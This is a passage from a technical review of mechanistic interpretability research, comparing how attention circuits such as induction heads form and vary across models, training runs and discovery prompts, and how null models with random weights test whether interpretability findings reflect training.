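Attention heads are numbered arbitrarily within each layer, so finding the same function in "layer 4, head 2" of two models would be a coincidence. Trott (2025), in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, proposes five better criteria for matching circuits: whether they have the same effect on behaviour, form at similar points in training, lie at similar depths, have similar internal structure and connections, and occupy similar positions in the space of possible weights.

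Trott tried this approach on previous-token heads, using four sizes of Pythia from 14 to 410 million parameters and nine random seeds for each size. Models that differed only in seed developed these heads at very similar times. The timing was also fairly similar across sizes, though larger models developed the heads earlier and faster and ended up with stronger ones. Trott measured only attention to the preceding token and did not ablate the heads, so these results concern timing and attention patterns more than function.

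### Pythia at many sizes

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked whole circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. They used four tasks: indirect object identification, greater-than, choosing a pronoun that fits a name, and making a verb agree with its subject, as in "The keys on the cabinet are". At each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest circuit that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

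In most model sizes, induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens of training. Name movers formed between 2 and 8 billion tokens, just before or while the models learned indirect object identification. Models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters improved on that task at about the same pace as the one with 160 million, so larger models did not always learn sooner.

Individual heads were much less stable than the models' performance. In the 160-million-parameter model, one name mover formed after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped copying names at about 30 billion. The main successor head, which raises the logit of the next item in a sequence such as the days of the week, also lost its function near the end of training as another head took over.

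To find out whether the algorithm changed too, Tigges and colleagues worked out how the finished 160-million-parameter model identifies indirect objects. As in GPT-2, S-inhibition heads use information from earlier heads to direct the name movers to the right name. The researchers then measured how much each step depended on the expected type of head at other checkpoints and in larger models. For the connection between S-inhibition heads and name movers, for example, they calculated

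share = effect of ablating the S-inhibition heads / effect of ablating all heads before the name movers

where both effects are changes in the logit difference that pass through the name movers. If the first effect is 1.2 and the second is 2.0, the share is 60%. Most shares were above 50%, and the heads that directly produce the answer accounted for more than 70% of performance. These values stayed steady after the circuit had formed, even as individual heads changed roles.

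This is good evidence that the division of labour persists when the heads that carry it out change. But if the share is 60%, other heads account for the remaining 40% of the effect, and that part of the computation could have changed. The researchers also studied the algorithm in this much detail for only one task.

Larger models tended to have circuits with more components (correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 across the four tasks). Unlike the larger models, the 160-million-parameter model did not use duplicate-token heads.

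Heads of the same type can have opposite effects in different model families. Copy suppression heads lower the logits of words that have already appeared and that the model strongly predicts. In GPT-2, they lower the logit of the correct name, and Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers. Pythia already strongly predicts both names when these heads act, so they mostly lower the logit of the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. Comparing only the types of heads in each family would not reveal this difference.

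Tigges and colleagues suggest that Pythia models of different sizes learn similar skills at similar times because they all learned from the same text, so each skill is useful equally often to all of them. But the models also share a basic architecture and a batch size, and Aoyama and colleagues found that batch size affects when induction heads form. Comparing Pythia models can test the effect of size, but it can't determine which of these shared conditions explains the similar timing.

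### Three models with about a billion active parameters

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) compared models from different families. Pythia 1B, from EleutherAI, and OLMo 1B, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), are ordinary transformers. OLMoE, also from Ai2, is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has 64 smaller networks, called experts, instead of a single MLP, and uses only eight of them for each token. The model therefore has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion for each token.

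Xu looked for induction heads, previous-token heads and attention sinks, which are heads that give much of their attention to the first token of the text, whatever that token is. The test sequences contained random tokens, with one token, A, repeated. Xu counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the correct token at least 50 times as strongly as a baseline for other positions. The table below uses a threshold of 30 for the other two types.

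| First sampled checkpoint (billions of tokens) with at least | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 induction heads | 6 | 23 | 20 |
| 30 previous-token heads | 6 | 117 | 20 |
| 10% of heads as attention sinks | 6 | 264 | 41 |
| 50% of heads as attention sinks | 300 | 264 | 419 |

These figures are upper limits, because Xu sampled at most ten checkpoints per model. OLMoE's first public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, already had the induction heads, so they could have formed at any time before that.

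The table may also exaggerate the delay in OLMo. In another measurement from the same paper, Pythia had a strong induction head by 2.1 billion tokens, which fits the timing Tigges and colleagues observed. OLMo's first induction head may have formed just as early, since one of Xu's tables implies that one was present at 2 billion tokens, though the text gives about 10 billion for the first. The gap between 6 and 23 billion tokens may therefore apply only to the third head. Requiring 30 previous-token heads is also a harder test for Pythia, which has 128 heads, than for OLMo, which has 256.

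Xu's main conclusion is that induction heads and attention sinks form in separate stages. OLMo supports this well. It had three induction heads at 23 billion tokens but no sinks until later, and sinks were still only 7% of its heads at 117 billion tokens. The evidence from OLMoE is weaker. Xu reports a 21-fold gap between the two stages, but that figure measures the sink stage at the point where half of the heads are sinks. Some sinks were already present at 20 billion tokens, and they passed 10% of heads at the next sampled checkpoint.

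Attention sinks also spread differently across models. Their share rose gradually in Pythia and OLMoE but jumped from 7% to 70% in OLMo between 117 and 264 billion training tokens. Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* (2024) describes checkpoints for every 1,000 training steps, so about 70 would fall in that interval. Examining some of them would show how sudden the change was.

### Which comparisons hold the corpus fixed

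Xu attributes the difference between OLMo and OLMoE to architecture, reasoning that both models were trained on DCLM, a large collection of filtered web pages. But the model card for OLMo 1B lists its training data as Dolma 1.7, an earlier collection from Ai2. *OLMoE* (2024), which introduced the mixture-of-experts model, describes that model's corpus as a mix of DCLM's main dataset and selected parts of Dolma 1.7.

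The two corpora therefore overlap but differ, and the difference affects what models learn. In a controlled comparison by OLMoE's developers, training on the new mix clearly improved results on all three benchmarks they measured. Judging by the checkpoint labels, OLMoE also processed about 4.2 million tokens per update, twice as many as OLMo.

None of the three pairs isolates a single cause:

| Pair | Corpus | Architecture |
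|---|---|---|
| Pythia and OLMo | The Pile / Dolma 1.7 | Both dense, but different designs |
| OLMo and OLMoE | Dolma 1.7 / DCLM with parts of Dolma 1.7 | Dense / mixture of experts |
| Pythia and OLMoE | The Pile / DCLM with parts of Dolma 1.7 | Dense / mixture of experts |

Xu acknowledges that corpus and architecture vary together in the comparison of when the first sinks appear, but elsewhere treats the first pair as a test of corpus and the second as a test of architecture. The difference in how sinks spread could come from the experts, the text, the batch size or the random seed.

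The models' similarities are easier to interpret than their differences. Induction heads formed in all three, so they don't depend on any one of these corpora or on having a single MLP in every layer. All three models also lacked attention sinks in their first two layers at every sampled checkpoint. Xu calls this an architectural constraint, which is plausible because other researchers have seen much the same pattern in Llama 2. But the earliest checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo add little support, because no layer in either model had sinks yet. Showing that the architecture is the cause would require changing it.

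### Heads that leave the induction circuit

The heads that first passed Xu's test for induction overlapped only partly with those that passed it at the end of training (0.33 in Pythia and OLMo, 0.29 in OLMoE). In OLMo, heads only joined the set, while in Pythia and OLMoE some also left. Tigges and colleagues had found such turnover in the Pythia family, and these results extend the finding to other models.

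A head that stops showing the induction pattern may still help with copying. In Pythia, the heads that stopped showing it became attention sinks. Removing them soon after they formed cut accuracy on repeated sequences by 10 percentage points, but removing them at the end of training had no clear effect. In OLMoE, one early induction head became a duplicate-token head, which attends to the earlier occurrence of the current token. Removing it at the end of training still cut accuracy by 3.1 points, a large loss because the model got only 4.8% of these predictions right.

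Another OLMoE head was a duplicate-token head throughout training and never showed the induction pattern, yet removing it cut accuracy by 3.2 points. A search based only on the induction pattern would therefore miss part of the circuit and exaggerate how much of it changes. These experiments had low baseline accuracy, and Xu warns that the heads that leave, and what they become, probably vary from run to run.

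### Switching the corpus during training

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) analyses a 124-million-parameter model whose training provides a natural experiment, because the data changed while the architecture and optimizer stayed the same. The model trained for 17,600 updates on a sample of FineWeb, a collection of web pages, and then for 8,000 updates on OpenWebText.

The same five heads passed the induction test at the end of the FineWeb phase and at the end of the OpenWebText phase. The strength of their induction pattern barely changed, and attention sinks made up 20.1% of all heads both times.

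Xu takes this as a sign that the method identifies a structure in the model rather than a statistic of the corpus. But the model may still have learned that structure from text. FineWeb and OpenWebText both consist of English web text and presumably contain many repeated phrases. If repetition keeps induction heads useful, they should still appear after this switch.

Xu acknowledges that the corpora are similar, that the model was already well trained when the text changed, and that the second phase covered only about 0.5 billion tokens. The name mover that Tigges and colleagues watched worked for more than 20 billion tokens before losing its function, so Xu's second phase may have been too short to show a head disappearing.

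The experiment also tests whether the heads persist, not why they formed. A more informative version would switch copies of the model to several kinds of text, including one with almost no reliable repetition, and train each for much longer. If the heads disappeared only in the copy trained on the text with little repetition, their survival on OpenWebText would be much stronger evidence that repetition maintains them. If they survived in that copy too, it might be because training does little to remove a circuit once it has formed.

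### How much of a difference comes from the seed

Differences between released models are hard to interpret without knowing how much the same model varies between training runs. The three models in Xu's larger comparison were each trained once, but Xu also trained a 51-million-parameter model six times with different seeds. The training data consisted of simple stories with an inserted memory task, in which a secret code word was followed by other text and then a question about the code.

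All six models learned the task, but Xu's method singled out heads in different places in different models. In one model, it singled out four heads in the first layer. Removing them after 4,000 updates cut accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing all 32 heads in the last two layers left accuracy at 83%. In a second model, the method singled out four heads in the last two layers, and removing them cut accuracy from 53% to 27%.

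Removing the first model's four heads from the second model also cut its accuracy to 25%, so Xu concludes that both models use the same four heads. Such a match would be very unlikely by chance, since there are 1,820 ways to choose four heads from 16. The random controls in the second model removed heads only from its last two layers, so they don't rule out that removing any four heads from its first layer might have done similar damage.

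Circuit location varies so much between seeds that finding a circuit in different places in two released models is weak evidence that their corpora differ. When a circuit forms during training may be a better measure, since Trott found this very consistent across seeds, at least for previous-token heads.

### Choosing better comparisons

Released models are most useful for testing how widely a circuit occurs and for showing that it doesn't need a particular condition. One model that clearly has the circuit without that condition is enough. Explaining why two models differ is much harder, because developers usually change many things at once. Even the tokenizer can affect a comparison of training texts, because it determines which tokens repeat and how often the same token follows them.

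Developers often train the models needed for a clean comparison while deciding how to build the final one. OLMoE's developers, for example, trained models on their new mix and on Dolma 1.7. If they kept the checkpoints, researchers could look for induction heads and attention sinks in both models and compare the effects of the two corpora with the architecture held fixed. Repeating each run with a few seeds would show whether any difference was larger than the variation between seeds.

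## Changing the prompts used to find a circuit

Researchers can avoid the confounding in comparisons of released models by studying one trained model and changing only the prompts they use to find the circuit (the discovery dataset). The weights stay the same, so any difference between the resulting circuits comes from the prompts or from the search. The model may process the two sets of prompts with different mechanisms, or the search may have selected different connections from the same mechanism.

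### One faithful circuit from two tasks

The usual search averages each edge's score over all the prompts and returns a single circuit. Rai and colleagues mixed two tasks, addition and entity binding, to see what happens when the prompts need different mechanisms. An addition prompt might be "10 + 50 =". In entity binding, the model is told that medicine is in box D and a rose is in box C, and it should complete "Box D contains the" with "medicine".

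They searched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with three sets of 600 prompts and kept the top 5% of edges each time.

| Discovery dataset | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The two specialised circuits barely work on each other's task, so Llama seems to use different mechanisms for the two tasks. The mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit specialised for it. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit's scores might conclude that Llama uses one mechanism for both.

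Of the mixed circuit's edges, about 55% are shared only with the entity-binding circuit, 15% only with the addition circuit, 28% with both and 2% with neither. This suggests that the search mostly combined pieces of the two specialised circuits.

Because scores are averaged over all the prompts, an edge can be included in the circuit even if it matters for only some of them. If half the prompts are addition prompts, and an edge scores 0.8 on those and 0 on the rest, its average is still 0.4, which may be enough to put it in the top 5%. Llama has about a million edges, so the top 5% contains tens of thousands.

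The mixture doesn't have to be even. In GPT-2 small, Rai and colleagues mixed prompts for indirect object identification with prompts for sequence completion, in which the model continues a repeated list. When indirect-object prompts made up 30% of the dataset, the circuit was 88% as faithful on that task as a circuit found using those prompts alone.

But mixing doesn't always produce a combined circuit. The results above came from the refined form of edge attribution patching that Kong and colleagues also used. With the plain form, the circuit from the mix of addition and entity binding scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding. Rai and colleagues claim only that mixing can produce a combined circuit, and that you can't tell from the circuit's faithfulness that it is combined.

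### Variants of a single task

Even a dataset for a single task may combine several mechanisms. To test this, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks. Each variant kept the relation between input and answer but changed the wording, complexity or vocabulary. For example, one variant of indirect object identification had three names instead of two, and another used labels such as "Person X". For entity binding, they varied the number of boxes and which of eight boxes the question was about.

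They found a circuit for each variant and ran transfer tests, which evaluate a circuit on prompts of another kind. The shortfall from variant i to variant j is

Δ(i→j) = f(Cⱼ, Dⱼ) − f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ)

where f(C, D) is the faithfulness of circuit C on test prompts D. If the circuit for variant j scores 0.90 on its own prompts and the circuit for variant i scores 0.70 on them, the shortfall is 0.20. They counted a transfer as a failure if the shortfall was larger than the random choice of test prompts could plausibly explain.

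They tested 136 pairs of variants across GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Task | Both directions work | One direction works | Neither works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. In sequence completion, the task closest to what induction heads do, every circuit transferred.

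The best evidence of different mechanisms within a task comes from the seven pairs in which neither circuit works for the other variant. Transfer in only one direction is harder to interpret. In Llama, a circuit found using sums of three numbers also worked for sums of two, but a circuit found using sums of two did not fully explain sums of three. The model may have two mechanisms, or one mechanism that it needs more of for the longer sum.

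Some of the failures may also be small, since a shortfall of about 0.03 counted as a failure for addition. The threshold allows for chance in the choice of test prompts but not in the search, which might have found a somewhat different circuit with 600 new prompts of the same kind.

Other failures are probably too large for this to explain. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the last box. The circuits for adjacent boxes in the list had an edge overlap of 0.60 to 0.76, compared with 0.41 for the circuits for the first and last boxes.

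### Grouping prompts by their attribution patterns

If a dataset may contain several mechanisms, one remedy is to separate the prompts into groups before looking for a circuit. Rai and colleagues call this data-driven circuit discovery. They first score every edge separately for each prompt. For each prompt, they then find the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total size of the scores, and record only which edges are in it. They compress each record into 20 numbers, use a standard clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar records, and run the usual circuit search on each group.

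The researchers gave the method an unlabeled mixture of indirect-object and sequence-completion prompts for GPT-2, and it produced seven groups, each with prompts from only one task. The circuits from the sequence-completion groups worked well on sequence completion and scored near zero on almost all indirect-object prompts. When the researchers divided the prompts at random instead, every circuit worked for both tasks.

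Within a task, the method separated the variants well in the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred to the other variant. For indirect objects, every prompt fell into a group made up mostly of its own variant. For entity binding, 87 to 99% of prompts did, compared with 50% under random assignment. But only four of the seven pairs produced circuits that clearly covered different variants, and dividing the prompts at random did so in two of the seven.

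For the other 129 pairs, grouping did not consistently reveal more structure than random division. Rai and colleagues also had to set the number of groups themselves, making it equal to the number of variants, after the automatic choice had produced too many. They therefore treat each group as an untested hypothesis about a mechanism.

Other researchers have found that prompts for one task fall into families. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divided addition problems into 64 types by the number of digits in each number, from one to eight. For each type, Sun ranked every edge in Gemma-2-2B by importance. Types with similar rankings formed about five families, including problems with a longer first number, a longer second number, or two equally long numbers.

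The number of families depends on how similar two rankings must be to count as the same. With a looser threshold, all 64 types belonged to one family. But Gemma was generally more accurate when the longer number came first, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. This gap means that Gemma doesn't treat 8-digit plus 2-digit problems the same as 2-digit plus 8-digit problems, though it could still use a single mechanism that works less well when the longer number comes second.

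The same components can also pass different signals on different prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced the signals passed between components on indirect-object prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The prompts clustered first by sentence template and then, within each template, by language. Comparing only which components are in each circuit would miss such differences.

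### Why edge overlap can mislead

The opposite can also happen when different edges perform the same function. Suppose two circuits have 100 edges each and share 60. Each has 40 edges that the other lacks, so 60 + 40 + 40 = 140 edges appear in at least one circuit, and the edge overlap is 60/140, or 0.43.

The 40 edges that differ may not mean that more than half of the mechanism has changed, because they could all belong to interchangeable routes. If the model has two routes for the same information and either is enough, a search that tries to keep the circuit small will tend to keep only one, and a slight difference between the prompts can determine which.

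The score also doesn't reflect which circuit the extra edges belong to. If a 60-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 140-edge one, the overlap is again 60/140, but the two may differ only because the search for the larger one was less strict.

An overlap of 0.43 is compatible with either explanation. In Rai and colleagues' experiments, the median overlap was 0.45 for pairs in which neither circuit transferred, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one direction, and 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both. When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated a search on Pythia-1.4B with new prompts of the same kind, the overlap averaged only 0.385.

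### Rare words and common words

Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their searches as part of a larger experiment on word frequency in the training text. Word frequency affects what models get right, as McCoy and colleagues found with GPT-4. A model might use a special circuit for common words, or the same circuit for both rare and common words.

The task is copying, and it doesn't depend on what the words mean. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten distractors and then the same five words again. The model should continue with the target, which induction heads can do.

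The researchers counted how often each token occurs in the Pile, Pythia's training text, and divided suitable words into four frequency bands with the same mix of word lengths. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt came from one band. A fifth condition, the control, drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. The researchers ran ACDC, the edge-by-edge search, three independent times per condition on each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

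The circuits did differ between bands, but hardly more than they differed between repeated searches in the same band:

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 |

The differences between the columns are small but statistically reliable, so word frequency influences which edges ACDC selects. It has little influence on how well the circuits work. On average, a circuit was 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate on its own band than on the others. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, circuits averaged 88% on their own band and 86% on the others.

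Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialisation. The edges that occur in at least three of the five conditions form a shared core. In the models above 70 million parameters, the edges common to all five conditions were less accurate than the full circuits, and the shared core closed at least 99% of that gap.

The edges common to all five did much worse by themselves. In Pythia-1.4B, they reached only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Redundancy can explain this. Suppose each of five circuits leaves out a different edge and uses a substitute. Their intersection lacks all five edges and all five substitutes, although each original edge appears in four circuits. Keeping the edges that appear in most circuits avoids this problem.

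They report that edges specific to one band improved accuracy on other bands by 81 to 97% as much as on their own band, but this probably overstates how much such edges help elsewhere. The edges they added to the common ones seem to have included everything else in a band's circuit, because the improvements match the full difference in accuracy between the common edges and the complete circuit. Many of those added edges also occur in other bands' circuits, so they would be expected to help there.

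The averages also obscure a substantial difference between the two directions of transfer. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92% accurate on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands were only 72% accurate on rare words. By Rai and colleagues' criterion, the circuits might well count as transferring in only one direction.

Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to circuit size, since the search kept more edges for rare words. They repeated the experiment on a task where the model chooses "is" or "are" to agree with a subject. In this task, circuits for rarer nouns were not consistently larger. Circuits again transferred broadly, but the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models, which supports their explanation of the asymmetry in the copying task. Rai and colleagues compared circuits with the same number of edges, so differences in size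 can't explain the one-way transfers they found.

Frequency did affect how early the model's predictions settled. When the researchers projected the residual stream onto the vocabulary after each layer, predictions for rare words typically settled 78 to 90% of the way through the network, compared with 61 to 72% for common words. They don't know what causes the delay. In the smallest model, frequency also affected accuracy, which rose from 30% on the rarest band of words to 67% on the most common. Training data can therefore affect how accurately a model predicts a word, and how early the prediction settles, without creating a separate copying circuit for that word.

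### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

How well a circuit seems to work also depends on which activations researchers leave unchanged when they test it. Suppose a circuit includes two of an attention head's 100 outgoing edges. Edge-level evaluation keeps the head's normal activation on those two edges and, on the other 98, replaces it with the activation from a corrupt prompt. Source-level evaluation keeps the normal activation on all 100 because the head is the source of at least one edge in the circuit.

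A circuit's accuracy under source-level evaluation therefore partly reflects connections that the search rejected. In Pythia-1.4B, Bayat Makou and colleagues measured about 12% accuracy when they kept only the edges common to all five conditions, and about 97% when they kept every edge leaving the same components. The gap grew from 22 points in Pythia-70M to 85 points in Pythia-1.4B, though it did not depend on size alone, since the models also differ in their number of layers and heads.

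Circuits found with different prompts may have quite different edges that start from nearly the same components. In a test that preserves whole components rather than individual edges, the two circuits become almost identical, so a transfer test can succeed even if neither circuit's selected edges work for the other's prompts. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, most circuit studies preserve whole components.

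### A control with two known mechanisms

A finding of no difference is only convincing if the method could have detected one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task in which a cue at the start of each prompt determined which of two rules applied. One rule was to find an earlier occurrence of the final token and copy what followed it. The other was to ignore the rest of the prompt and give an answer from a fixed table memorised during training.

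Seven of the ten models learned both rules. Before looking for circuits, the researchers checked whether the rules used different parts of the network. In six models, removing the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and removing the MLPs in the same layers did the reverse. They used only these six for the rest of the test.

Repeated searches for the same rule gave circuits with an average overlap of 0.79, and these transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, not far above the 0.14 expected from their sizes alone. A circuit for one rule got 58% of the other rule's prompts right, compared with 50% for guessing between the two rules' answers. Adding the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

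The method can therefore detect a difference as large as the one between copying and using a memorised table, so Pythia is unlikely to have a separate table-like mechanism for copying common words. But the researchers chose models in which attention heads and MLPs had clearly separate roles. Two mechanisms that share most of their components would be harder to tell apart, and pretrained models may contain many such pairs.

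### Consistency and specificity

All these studies compare circuits by their edges. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares their components instead, and finds that the result depends on whether the components are whole layers or single neurons. It covers six tasks, including addition, indirect object identification and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

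For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores. The task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half of the prompts. Consistency is the share of a single prompt's selected components that belong to this circuit. If 23 components are selected for a prompt and 20 of them are in the task's circuit, consistency is 87%.

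Specificity depends on how much removing one task's circuit damages other tasks. Suppose that removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 percentage points, and removing other tasks' circuits lowers accuracy on addition by 58 points on average. The specificity gap is the difference, which is only 2 points.

| Measure | Attention heads and MLP layers | Individual MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
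| Median consistency | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Average specificity gap | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits of heads and layers were consistent but not specific, and the reverse was true for circuits of neurons. A second attribution method gave the same pattern, with a slightly larger gap of 5.4 points for heads and layers.

The lack of specificity may come largely from the MLP layers. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, so the top 10% for each prompt contains about 23. The Gemma circuits consisted almost entirely of MLP layers, and the model has only 26 of these, so the circuit for every task must have included most of them. Removing most of the MLP layers would damage nearly anything the model does.

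Attention heads may be more specific to a task. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared prompts that state a task, such as naming a country's capital, with prompts that only give examples. Some heads were active for both kinds of prompt and produced the same outputs, so a large change in wording can leave part of the mechanism unchanged. Unrelated tasks often used different heads.

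The low consistency of neurons is less surprising if each neuron follows its own simple rule, as Nikankin and colleagues found in earlier work on arithmetic, because different sums will then use different neurons. The few neurons that recur can still matter a great deal, like the 28 that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama. In Li and Subramani's experiments, removing a task's recurring neurons usually hurt that task far more than removing another task's. The exception was indirect object identification, where removing the recurring neurons left accuracy unchanged. This fits the evidence from GPT-2 that the task relies mostly on attention heads.

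Sparse autoencoders are small networks that describe a model's activations as combinations of many features, only a few of which are active at once. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits made of these features were about as specific as circuits of neurons and only slightly more consistent, so they did little to combine the advantages of both levels.

The choice of attribution method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. For circuits of heads and layers, the circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while those that a single method found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. A researcher comparing addition circuits from two research groups could easily mistake a difference in method for a difference in the model.

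### New mechanism or new search result

Rai and colleagues found that many circuits fail on other prompts for the same task, and Bayat Makou and colleagues found that very different circuits work about equally well. These results are compatible because the two groups changed the prompts in different ways. Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced common words with rare ones, which leaves a copying rule unchanged and mostly affected which edges the search selected. Rai and colleagues made changes such as adding a third name or asking about the eighth box instead of the first. These may change which information the model has to find and where, and they sometimes triggered different mechanisms.

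Transfer tests can separate these cases, which overlap scores cannot, if researchers also know how much the circuit varies when the search is repeated. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested circuits on fresh prompts from the same band and found almost no loss of accuracy, even when repeated searches produced circuits that shared few edges. It would be useful to repeat the searches for Rai and colleagues' seven most divergent pairs. If several circuits found for one variant all work equally well on that variant and all fail on the other, the difference between the variants' circuits is unlikely to be an accident of the search.

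Even when a circuit found on rare words is enough to copy common ones, the model might normally copy common words another way. Researchers could test this by removing the rare-word circuit's edges from the full model. If the model can then no longer copy either kind of word, it depends on those edges for both. They would need to remove individual edges rather than whole components, because removing important MLP layers also worsens performance on unrelated tasks.

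Bayat Makou and colleagues also exchanged activations between prompts with common words and prompts with rare words, replacing the residual stream at the last position of one with that of the other. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the output followed the prompt that supplied the activation at least 94% of the time, and whether the two prompts came from the same band made almost no difference. However, the exchange worked best late in the network, and in two of the models it worked best at the last layer. By then the stream may already contain the answer, so the result mainly indicates that the model represents rare and common answers in the same way. The model could still have computed those answers differently in earlier layers.

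## Control tests on random networks and competing explanations

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested their search on small transformers in which they had already confirmed two separate mechanisms. The opposite test uses a null model, a comparison network that cannot contain the learned mechanism, such as the same architecture with random weights. Researchers run the whole analysis on it, from the prompts to the final score. If the result is much the same as for the trained model, it is not evidence that training produced a mechanism.

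*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the scans with a standard method. The method tested a great many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for chance matches, and it found some whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the pictures.

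### Sentiment in an untrained BERT

The paper's main example uses BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, with all its weights randomised. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged its activations over each sentence and looked for directions that correlated with whether the review was positive. Several directions passed the usual 5% threshold for significance. The researchers deliberately repeated the error from the salmon study, and a standard correction for multiple tests would remove it.

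In a larger test with 1,000 sentences, the researchers trained linear probes to read sentiment from the trained BERT and from 100 randomised copies. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies.

A random network can do this because the words themselves indicate the sentiment. BERT looks up the same vector for "terrible" every time, even if that vector is random. This BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, and two random vectors with that many dimensions are almost at right angles. If "terrible" is one of 20 words in a sentence, the average of the 20 vectors has an overlap of about 1/20, or 0.05, with the vector for "terrible". If the word is absent, the overlap is typically around 0.01 or less. A probe can therefore learn which words occur in negative reviews. Random layers distort the vectors, but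 a probe can still read much of this information.

The probe can read sentiment from the random network, so a similar score on the trained BERT does not show that BERT learned to compute sentiment. Nor does it show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, since a probe that can score this well by spotting words is a poor way to detect anything subtler.

To decide whether a trained model beats its null models, the researchers calculate

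p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of null models. If three out of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 null models, the lowest possible value is 1/21, which is just under 0.05.

### What each null model rules out

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several kinds of null model. They keep different amounts of the trained model, and each is used to answer a different question.

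| Null model | What it keeps | What beating it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | Architecture and input text | Training contributed something |
| Some blocks reinitialised | Trained weights elsewhere | Training those blocks contributed something |
| Activations randomly rotated | Distances and angles between activations | The result depends on particular neurons or directions |
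| Partly trained checkpoint | Everything learned so far | Later training contributed something |
| Shuffled labels | The trained network | The method is not just fitting noise |

Rotation turns all the activations together, as you might turn a globe, so a linear probe can read them as well as before. But each neuron now carries a mixture of what many neurons carried. A claim that a particular neuron tracks the last digit of a number should therefore fail after a rotation, but a claim that the months form a circle should still hold.

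A test on place names shows why the choice of control matters. Researchers trained probes to read latitude and longitude from the 160-million-parameter Pythia model and from copies that kept its trained embeddings but had random weights in every later block. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, while probes on the output of the random blocks explained about 38%. Probes on the trained blocks did better than those on the random blocks, clearly so by the final layers, but only slightly better than those on the embeddings.

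So most of the geographic information that the probe could read was in the embeddings. Embeddings are learned in training, and the co-occurrence theory predicts that they contain such information. A control with random blocks can therefore show whether the later layers add anything, but not whether the model learned geography from text.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on sparse autoencoders, which many researchers use to find the parts from which they build circuits. An autoencoder learns features called latents, and researchers hope that each one will stand for something recognisable. Heap and colleagues mainly used a version that keeps the values of the 32 largest latents and sets the rest to zero.

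Each autoencoder had 64 times as many latents as an activation has numbers, which comes to about 262,000 for Pythia-6.9B. Heap and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each layer they sampled, using 100 million tokens of text. They did this for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model with its original starting weights, before any training
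- the trained model with every weight replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained embeddings and output vectors left in place
- a control that kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred

The control received no usable information about the text, so its latents should have been impossible to explain.

To score a latent, they showed another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, passages that activated it and asked for an explanation. They then marked tokens in new passages, and Llama used the explanation to judge whether the marks were in the right places. The score is the probability that Llama ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect judgement gives 1.

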